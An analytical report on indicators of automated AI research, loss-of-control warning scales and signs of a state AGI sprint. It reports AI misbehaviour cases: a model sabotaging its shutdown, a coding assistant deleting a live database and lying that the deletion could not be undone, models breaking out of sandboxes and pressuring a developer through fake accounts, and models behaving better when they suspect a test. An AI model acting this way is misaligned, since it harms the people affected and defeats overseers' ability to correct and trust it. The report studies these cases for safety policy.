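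OpenAI's September report also said that agents wrote mainly research and infrastructure code in January, and that by August they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance dropped at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, as in the Amdahl's law model. It did not report whether researchers had taken on new kinds of work.

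Researchers interviewed for the November report had mixed impressions. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. Such impressions can be wrong or lag behind the newest model.

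Companies are also starting to publish measurements of R&D progress. In November, OpenAI published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use such measures to set limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). These curves fall short of the CSET indicator in that loss can fall because of better methods or more compute, and only a figure for compute would separate the two. Kaplan also pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A breakthrough there would not show up in the curve.

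METR's estimate for Anthropic covers the results of both stages because it uses benchmark scores, but the estimated speed-up depends on which developers' models are measured. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, compared with 1.4 times for models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the speed-up smaller than it looks, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

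A company can also leave the most important part out of its public summary. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the unpublished version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

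### OpenAI's 46% and RAND's 50% trigger

OpenAI's 46% looks very close to one of RAND's sample triggers, AI automating more than 50% of AI research. A straight line through the figures for March and October would cross 50% in December 2026. But the two percentages measure different things. RAND's is a share of all AI research. OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over. The two are connected roughly as follows, if both are weighted by hours of work:

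share of research that AI does = share handed to AI × success rate on that share

Two invented companies show how far apart they can be.

| | Share of research handed to agents | Success rate | Share of all research that agents complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Company B | 80% | 46% | 37% |

Company A is far above 50% on OpenAI's measure, but its agents do about half as much of the research as Company B's. The success rate can also fall while automation rises, because as researchers come to trust their agents, they hand over harder work, and the agents fail at it more often.

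The 46% counts only tasks that agents finished unaided. If an agent does nine-tenths of a task and a person corrects one mistake, the task adds nothing to the unaided success rate. In the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If only unaided work counts, a 46% success rate would be too low to meet the trigger, because AI would do only 46% of the research even if researchers handed over every task. If partly finished work also counts, OpenAI could be above or below 50%, and nobody outside could tell without knowing how much work its researchers hand over.

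Anthropic has published the closest match to RAND's trigger. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The Rundown AI reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they would take people, and counted Claude as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision.

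On that measure Anthropic was about halfway to the trigger. A straight line through the two figures would reach 50% in about February 2027, but two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The 26% is lower than the 41% implied by the speed-up calculation for RAND's trigger. One reason may be that AI speeds up work it does not lead. A person who writes the plan and checks each step can finish much sooner with AI doing the typing, but Anthropic's measure would not count that task toward Claude's share.

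The published figures do not show that the trigger has been met, and OpenAI's 46% could not have shown that. To apply the trigger to OpenAI, a government would need the share of research hours that OpenAI's staff hand to agents and a rule for counting work that people and agents do together.

### The thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations*

An earlier workshop produced a shorter list aimed at developers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors work in North America and China, drew on two days of discussion among 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. Participants generally agreed on two thresholds and on the safeguards companies should have in place before reaching them. Clymer and colleagues described the thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action.

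A developer crosses Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues consider the threshold crossed if giving up AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This test doesn't require measuring the share of research that AI does.

AI agents cross Threshold Two if they can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with no more human help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. They must also do so with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths. Clymer and colleagues noted that AI might never cross this threshold, since improvements in software alone may not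 be enough.

Their indicators for Threshold One are how much code agents write on their own, whether agents can do tasks that would take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff think the agents are. Task length and staff opinions are also on CSET's list. For Threshold Two they added the pace of algorithmic progress, scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and controlled trials that compare staff working with and without AI. The trials and dangerous-capability tests are the main indicators missing from CSET's later list. The benchmark ladder, spending and hiring are only on CSET's list.

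Clymer and colleagues thought growing automation was unlikely to catch developers off guard, while Toner and colleagues called it a potential source of major strategic surprise. Both could be right, because a company can watch its own research change for months while governments see almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues also noted that, at the time, no official body had a way to assess models that companies used only internally.

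They proposed no metric for Threshold Two, for much the same reason that CSET's participants could not settle their dispute. Developers can see when improvement has levelled off, but they cannot tell from a gradually flattening trend whether it will keep flattening.

Threshold One is easier to check, and OpenAI has inadvertently come close to doing so. For its November report, it asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months' access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, just short of the half in Threshold One, although that threshold applies to a whole company rather than a team. The answers are also guesses about a choice nobody has had to make, and the programmers in the randomised trial who worked more slowly with AI had guessed that it made them faster. A controlled trial would be better evidence, but people who value their agents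 this highly may not volunteer to work without them.

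## The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels for loss of control

CSET's indicators track the share of AI research that AI does, but not whether people still control the systems doing it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili et al., February 2026) addresses that question and follows Cold War warning practice more closely than the other AI proposals do. It lists seven indicators, matches them to observed cases and proposes a warning scale from Level 0 to Level 5.

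All three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit think tank. Between April and October 2025 the institute held four closed meetings of its AI Risk Reduction working group, whose members come from frontier developers, safety research organisations, universities and policy groups. It also interviewed AI researchers and ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. The institute concluded from the exercises that policymakers had little idea of what a loss of control would involve. Members of the group wanted to know whether any warning shots had already happened and how anyone would recognise one. The warning levels proposed in response have no official standing.

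Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat loss of control as a hypothetical state. They consider only language models and agents built on them, not AGI.

They also separate losing control *of* AI, where a system gets around its safety measures, from losing control *to* AI, where people hand over decisions or can no longer resist what they do not understand. Their working group expected models to gain influence over the economy and public decisions gradually. But all seven indicators describe how AI systems behave, and none measures how much people have handed over. They would miss, for example, a ministry that approved every recommendation from an AI adviser without reading it.

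### Seven indicators, eleven cases

| Indicator | What it covers | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to follow instructions | Gaps in the model's written reasoning; invented explanations |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with the target |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use |
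| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, including by hiding errors | Old behaviour returning after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, tools or outside help beyond set limits | Unexpected network connections, permission requests or data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal because it earned good results in training | Failure in new settings; obeying the letter of a rule but not its purpose |
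| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated deployments | Unlogged changes to the model; declining truthfulness |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest of these to monitor, because security teams already watch for odd network traffic. Scheming is the hardest, because a system that schemed successfully would leave few visible signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also classed recursive self-improvement as the most worrying form of drift. This grouping is awkward, because a system that redesigns itself would call for a very different response from a chatbot that slowly becomes less truthful.

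The evidence for the warning levels consists of eleven cases, most of them from research. In one study, models learned to pick out users who were open to manipulation, even when they made up only 2% of users, and behaved normally with everyone else. In another, OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour for some models but did not end it. The case of goal misgeneralisation involved an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game. The coin had always been at the far right of the level, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end.

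Of the eleven cases, scheming and self-preservation each appear in four, deception in three, goal misgeneralisation in two, and manipulation and drift in one each. None is classed as unauthorised resource acquisition, although the summary claims that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, research and production (real use by businesses or the public). This gap comes more from how the report classifies cases than from a lack of evidence. In a test before GPT-4's release, for example, the model got help from a hired worker after lying about being human. The report counts this only as deception, self-preservation and scheming, even though the definition of unauthorised resource acquisition includes recruiting people through manipulation.

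Other cases have little to do with control. Researchers found security flaws in about 12% of 7,700 files of AI-generated code, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation. But they also explain that models pick up such flaws from the public code in their training data. Insecure code would be about as common whether or not anyone was losing control of AI, so it has almost no diagnostic value.

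### The scale

The institute modelled its colour-coded scale on others that officials know, including Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings pointing to the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; and/or sporadic behaviour in deployment |
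| 3, high | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or indicators becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems able to operate outside intended limits while undermining safety mechanisms |
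| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system successfully pursuing misaligned goals, with cascading effects |

The institute's levels record what has already happened, whereas Britain's terrorism levels rate how likely an attack is, so readers have to make their own forecasts. The institute's levels also combine how common an event is with how bad it was. The WHO's pandemic phases measured only spread, so in 2009 it declared its highest phase for a new influenza although most cases were mild.

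Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to state the current warning level, saying the question was outside the scope of their research, but their evidence can be used to test which level applies.

### Applying the scale to the 2025 incident

In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on software changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that the deletion could not be undone, which delayed the recovery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues called the event isolated and quickly contained, and linked it to deception, self-preservation and scheming.

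| Level | Criterion | Did the incident meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Isolated production incident | Yes |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern | No |
| 3 | Two or more indicators in the same system | Yes |
| 3 | Indicators becoming more frequent or sophisticated | A single event cannot show this |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents | No |
| 4 | Three or more indicators in a single case | Yes |
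| 4 | Strategic concealment | Yes, on the institute's account |
| 4 | Measurable harm | Yes |
| 4 | Able to operate outside limits while undermining safety mechanisms | Debatable |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised | No |

The incident rules out Levels 0 and 1, because it happened in production. Above that, the answer depends on how a reader takes the semicolons and the "and/or". Let A to E stand for the five Level 4 criteria in the order of the table. The wording supports at least two rules:

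strict: (A and B and C and D) or E

loose: A or B or C or D or E

A is false, while B, C and D are true. Under the loose rule, the world was at Level 4, "severe", because one assistant had wrecked one database. Under the strict rule, Level 4 depends on E. The assistant ignored its instructions, but a capacity for autonomous operation suggests something more lasting than its behavior in a single session. If E is false, the incident does not meet Level 4, and the same strict reading of Level 3 puts it at Level 2.

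The shortened scale in the report's summary makes the problem worse because it drops the "and/or" and lists only one criterion for Level 3, multiple production incidents with consistent patterns. A reader of the summary would therefore put the incident at Level 2 or Level 4, but not Level 3.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma gave a third answer, that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. People could still reverse this incident, so it would reach Level 3 at most. Reversibility is a better test than the printed criteria because it is closest to the definition of loss of control, but unfortunately the Level 4 criteria do not include it.

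The loose rule also gives Level 4 to the insecure code, since flaws in 12% of files are surely widespread and the rule requires no concealment or harm. Levels 1 and 2 also overlap. Two laboratory studies of deception would satisfy Level 1 because both come from research, and Level 2 because they point to the same indicator.

It is also unclear whether the level describes one AI system or many. "Widespread" can only apply to many systems, while "three or more indicators in a single case" applies to one. There is no time limit either. If an incident counts forever, the level can never fall, however well AI systems behave afterwards. Two careful analysts could report "medium" and "severe" from the same facts. This is the sort of mechanical reading that Patton feared from a war thermometer, but without a machine's consistency.

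### Overlapping indicators

The incident easily met three indicators. An AI agent that makes a mistake, hides it and gives a false account of what happened would meet the same three. The false account is deception, hiding errors is part of the definition of self-preservation, and evading oversight is part of the definition of scheming. Hiding and lying about one mistake is therefore enough to meet a Level 4 criterion.

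Overlap between indicators is harmless in a catalogue, where an official who sees only the false account can look it up under deception and another who sees the missing record can look under self-preservation. It becomes a problem when somebody counts the indicators, because three descriptions of one act are then treated as three pieces of evidence. Ramsey and Boerner handled the same difficulty with war indicators by grouping related ones. Here one could group scheming, deception and manipulation as concealment, self-preservation and resource acquisition as resistance, and misgeneralisation and drift as wrong goals, and move the hiding of errors into concealment. The database incident would then fall under concealment, and perhaps wrong goals as well, so it would no longer meet the three-indicator criterion.

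### How Apollo and RAND draw the line

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) classified the same database incident as a "deviation" rather than loss of control in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, the "Loss of Control Playbook" of the safety organisation Apollo Research. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.

They reached this by extracting 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works to see what other writers meant by the term. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They scored each scenario for severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). None of the 12 cost less than about $30 billion. They set the lower boundary much lower, at $1.4 billion, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. Events above it are "bounded"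 loss of control if people can eventually contain them, and "strict" loss of control if they are permanent and affect all of humanity. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

Apollo argues for the high boundary on the grounds that an overly broad definition would lead people to "cry wolf" and make the risk look speculative. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this covers an assistant that ignores a code freeze, though Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended that. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude such a case.

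Stix and colleagues differ from the institute largely because their purposes differ. The incident can indicate a future loss of control without itself being a loss of control, and Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. The problem with the institute's scale is that a reader who sees "severe" will take it to describe loss of control itself.

Apollo's scoring has a flaw of its own. Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and entered the same estimate on both axes:

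score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The national threshold of $1.4 billion scores 62 on each axis. A database loss of $1 million, an invented figure, would score 41, or two-thirds as much, although the loss is 1,400 times smaller. More importantly, every event gets the same score on both axes, so the second axis adds no information. A system that nobody could shut down but that had done little damage would score low on both, although this is the most important case for a warning system to detect. The institute could fix this by scoring persistence separately, based on how long operators took to stop the system and whether they fully succeeded. It could use the same measure to separate Level 3 from Level 4.

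The playbook has no warning levels. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control or at what threshold, so they advised governments to look instead at where an AI system operates, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. All of these are observable before anything goes wrong. These factors also matter for malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues expect to cause some disasters and which the institute's indicators mostly miss. A faulty system with control of a power grid might show no scheming, deception or self-preservation beforehand.

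The RAND report on loss-of-control emergencies by Somani and colleagues came out in July 2025, seven months before the institute's. It found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Somani and colleagues asked governments to agree with developers on a definition and on criteria for detection. The institute's seven indicators are a serious attempt at those criteria. Its warning levels only partly provide emergency thresholds, because the institute attached no action to any level and left risk-reduction measures to later publications.

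### Laboratory evidence and real accidents

Critics often say that the set-ups in the research cases are contrived, because experimenters give a model a goal, a threat to that goal and a convenient way to misbehave. Such a test can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but the rate it produces is a poor guide to ordinary use. The institute partly allows for this by giving laboratory findings a low warning level. Varying the set-up also helps. In the shutdown experiments, testing clearer instructions showed that ambiguity explained some of the behaviour but not all of it.

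Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four accidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

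The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. The evaluators had turned off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so the 21% rate does not apply to customers' use.

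These events fit neither of the institute's categories, research and production. If they count as research, they are Level 1 or 2 on its scale. If they count as production because they affected outsiders, they are at least Level 3, because there were several incidents with a similar pattern.

The accidents also cast doubt on the balance of the indicators. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed them on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also monitored its Mythos 5.1 model and found concerning actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Those actions were aimed at finishing the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal or long-running deception. The institute's cases lean towards hidden goals, while much of the evidence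 from 2026 concerns AI agents that pursue an assigned task too hard. Such agents could still cause a loss of control, but officials would need to look for them differently, for instance by counting how often agents exceed their permissions.

The term "widespread" remains undefined, even with a rate below 0.01%. If a developer monitored 10 million outputs a day, up to 1,000 of them could be concerning at that rate.

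### When models suspect a test

One of the institute's cases is a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested. A fall in bad behaviour during tests can therefore mean either that a model has improved or that it has become better at spotting tests.

The effect can be large. The rate that testers see is

observed rate = (share of tests suspected × rate when suspicious) + (share not suspected × rate when not)

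If a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use and 1% of those it suspects are tests, and it suspects 30% of them, the observed rate of misbehavior is 7.3%. If a successor has the same tendencies but suspects 96%, the observed rate falls to 1.4%.

Anthropic's sandbox results for its newest models raise this question. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems, to see what its models would do. The results come from release coverage in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The second column of figures gives the share of audits in which a model's internal state showed that it treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice. Those figures come from Anthropic's safety documentation, as cited in *Anthropic should measure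 the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 was not meaningfully better than Opus 5.5, but both were far better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 strayed in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and a rough estimate suggests that most of this improvement is genuine rather than a result of the newer model suspecting a test more often. The estimate assumes that a model never strays when it suspects a test, which is the assumption most favourable to the suspicion explanation, and that Mythos 5 suspected a test as often as Opus 5 did, in 32% of scenarios. Mythos 5 would then have strayed in 39 ÷ 0.68, or about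 57%, of the scenarios it took to be real. Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of scenarios, so with the same tendencies it would have strayed in about 33% of all scenarios, far more than the actual 3.1%.

That conclusion depends on awareness figures, none of which comes from the sandbox test, so it is unclear how often each model suspected a test in the sandbox scenarios. If Mythos 5.2 had suspected one in about 95% of them, the same calculation would give a rate of about 3%, and suspicion could account for the whole drop.

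XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limit of its assessment, that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. cheema objects that Anthropic measured how often this awareness occurs but did not estimate how much, or in which direction, it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

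Low rates of misbehavior in tests could still predict safe behavior in real use, because a model that suspects a test nearly all the time might suspect one there too and stay cautious. Developers could check this by measuring how often models suspect a test in ordinary customer sessions. Until they do, low rates are weak evidence of safety. High rates are more reliable evidence, because a model that misbehaves while suspecting a test is unlikely to behave better unobserved. Bad test results should therefore count for more than good ones on a warning scale.

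A single worldwide level also gives little information about particular models. Suppose one model cheats on 1% of its test tasks and another on 60%. Cheating fits the institute's definition of goal misgeneralisation, which includes meeting a requirement while defeating its purpose. Because the results come from tests, the scale would record both as Level 1, or Level 2 if several studies agreed. With a level for each model, a government could see which products to keep out of sensitive work. The 1% might be too low because, as with the sandbox results, the model may have suspected it was being tested. The 60% would be a concern even if it were also an underestimate.

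### Warnings that come too late

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in use at scale, and that AI could act faster than people can respond. Acting at a lower level may not be early enough, because even Level 3 requires several production incidents or other signs that a problem is spreading. The level rises as failures accumulate, so the scale relies largely on trailing indicators. A system that hid its behaviour well would keep the level low. Delay also makes containment harder, and Somani and colleagues warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

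The most capable models can also cause trouble outside production. During external testing, a partner of Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which the company rated as low severity. This may be a case of unauthorised resource acquisition, the one indicator for which the institute's report has no case. Because it happened in a test, it would by itself put the scale at Level 1, "low". The emergency that Wasil and colleagues described would unfold inside a company, so it too would register at Level 1 until very late. Counting a developer's internal use as production would close this gap, provided that governments hear about such incidents.

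Officials may be readier to act than the unfinished scale suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported that a majority of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. These opinions can't replace a warning level, but they suggest interest in one. The institute could start with an inexpensive response for Level 2, such as requiring an independent review of each production incident within a fixed number of days. The review would determine how long the operators took to regain control.

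## Indicators of a state sprint toward AGI

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale tracks how AI systems behave, but to warn of a state sprint, officials would have to detect a government's decision, which that government may hide. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND crisis exercise on what American officials might do after learning of a sprint.

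### The Two Moonshots exercise

The players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first turn, they receive US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims its AI has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. Sessions last two hours, according to Girven, also of RAND.

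The imagined programme's $200 billion budget is large but plausible. It is about 1% of China's GDP, while Levin and Maas (2020) estimate in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years. The deadline is less plausible, since the Manhattan Project took about three and a half years and Apollo about eight.

The intelligence reports gave players the secret that a real warning system would find hardest to obtain, but the players still lacked much of the information they needed. They had to judge whether a 12-month timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They debated what was holding AI companies back and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to be able to assess that advantage quickly.

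The players drew opposite policy recommendations from the same intelligence report, depending on these judgements. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage favoured an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China or speed up American progress. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

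On monitoring, Predd and colleagues conclude that the government needs people who understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and an agreed way of working with the companies that build it. The report's main findings don't name signs that would reveal a Chinese programme, and the exercise doesn't need any, because in its scenario the intelligence agencies have already found the programme.

RAND describes each scenario in the series as both an acute crisis and a "signpost" on the path to transformative AI. "Signpost" here means a whole event that shows which future is arriving, though some writers use the word for an indicator. By the time this signpost appears, the programme has a budget and a deadline, so a government that wanted earlier warning would need smaller signs.

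### The closest thing to a published list

There appears to be no published list of indicators for a centralised national AGI programme, Chinese or American. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still treated the detection of secret AI projects as an open question.

The nearest substitute is CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which sets out 31 general indicators of Chinese progress toward "general AI", meaning broadly capable software that need not resemble human intelligence. The indicators include larger budgets, new buildings, the "disappearance" of significant researchers and more breeding of laboratory primates. In the paper's prototype system, analysts turn the indicators into Chinese and English keywords. Software then searches for these in news, scholarly papers and a database of Chinese scientists and organisations,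 and alerts analysts to matches.

Hannas and colleagues called the list a first attempt, and it is not specific to a sprint. Better algorithms, faster chips and rising investment would accompany any progress in Chinese AI, whoever directed it. Other entries, such as "black" (secret) AI programmes, are what a government would be trying to detect rather than observable signs of it.

Analysts can easily miss a sign, as one research team found in Wuhan. In 2020 the team compiled Chinese state grants for brain-related AI research, which averaged about $118,000 in 2018. It treated two grants to researchers at a university in Wuhan, worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, as outliers and left them out of its totals. It also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in the city in May 2021. The team recognised Wuhan's importance only in the following months, when a state institute announced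 a general AI project that used the centre.

Hindsight probably makes these signs look clearer than they were, since both grants paid for brain mapping. But a trigger set in advance, such as reviewing any grant ten times the average, would have caught both. CSET's later study *Wuhan's AI Development* describes the city as a test bed for AI that learns by interacting with real surroundings. A watch list focused only on large language models could miss that approach.

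### Candidate signs and their ordinary explanations

Other works mention possible signs of a sprint while addressing different questions. Levin and Maas asked when a government would find a sprint worthwhile. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists ways to detect a covert project that breaks a treaty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, traces the goal of AGI through Chinese policy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines how rivals might misread each other.

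The table combines the signs from these works. The ratings are judgements that do not come from the works, and are based on comparing a sprint with ordinary industrial policy and commercial secrecy.

| Sign | Named by | Ordinary explanation | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority gathers AI chips or computing centres | Hannas and colleagues; AI Frontiers | Chip shortages; a national cloud service | Moderate if other users lose their chips, otherwise low |
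| New data centres and power supply | Barnett | Commercial demand | Low |
| Large purchases, or opaque state funding of companies | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*; Levin and Maas | Industrial policy; other military work | Low to moderate |
| Researchers vanish or stop publishing | Hannas and colleagues | Commercial secrecy; a change of job | Low for individuals, moderate for a group |
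| Leading researchers move into one organisation | Hannas and colleagues; Barnett | A well-funded new institute | High if they leave several rivals at once |
| AI policy abruptly becomes more nationalistic, for example through new secrecy rules | Levin and Maas | Fear of spies or hackers; trade disputes | Low |
| Official directives name AGI as a goal | Johnson | Long-term industrial policy | Low, unless they set a deadline and a budget |

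Industrial policy usually adds chips, money and people to a sector. A sprint would also take them away from other uses, so reallocation is a stronger indicator of a sprint than growth. A government that bought a million chips might be building a cloud service for its hospitals and universities, but ordinary policy would be a less convincing explanation if it ordered competing companies to hand over their chips.

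Even a state that pools its chips may not be sprinting toward AGI. Barnett points out that a state expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese companies have reorganised around a shortage of high-end chips and spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones. A government could reasonably respond to such a shortage by pooling the country's chips and sharing them out.

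Construction would be easier to detect for a larger project. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts, less than a big aluminium smelter uses. A programme on the scale of Two Moonshots would be harder to hide. If half of the $200 billion went to computing capacity at $50,000 a chip, including buildings, it would pay for 2 million chips. They would need about 3 gigawatts, the output of three large nuclear reactors. But large data centres often take more than a year to build, so a 12-month programme would have to take over many existing ones, and the first sign might be customers losing access to their cloud services.

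Spending is another possible indicator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for purchases of chips, raw materials and data centre components, and rates such financial intelligence as feasible within a year. Much of this monitoring would miss smuggled chips because, as Barnett notes, they may have no formal records.

Budget size alone is a weaker indicator than it used to be. Levin and Maas roughly defined a sprint as a programme with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, beyond the means of private companies. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured funding of several billion dollars a year. American technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so a very large budget no longer suggests a state programme. It would still stand out in China, where companies spend far less.

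A government sprinting toward AGI may find it harder to hide its staff than its spending. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best AI researchers secretly because there are so few. Levin and Maas argued similarly in 2020 that a secret American or Chinese sprint would probably have caused persistent rumours, and they knew of none.

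The movements of well-known scientists may not reveal a state sprint toward AGI. Levin and Maas noted that a sprint would not need a central site like Los Alamos, since a state could secretly support private companies at many sites and leave the researchers in their usual jobs. Also, as AI systems do more of the research, a project needs fewer well-known scientists, so their movements reveal less.

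Directives are easy to find but are weak evidence of a sprint, since China has declared its ambitions for years. Its 2017 AI plan set a goal of world leadership by 2030. Johnson describes AGI as a top priority within an increasingly centralised planning system, with local programmes from 2020 and a national "AI+" plan in August 2025. The think tank SCSP (2025) counted at least two Chinese institutes that openly pursued AGI. None of this amounts to a sprint. By contrast, the fictional intelligence in Two Moonshots was alarming because it included a date and a sum of money.

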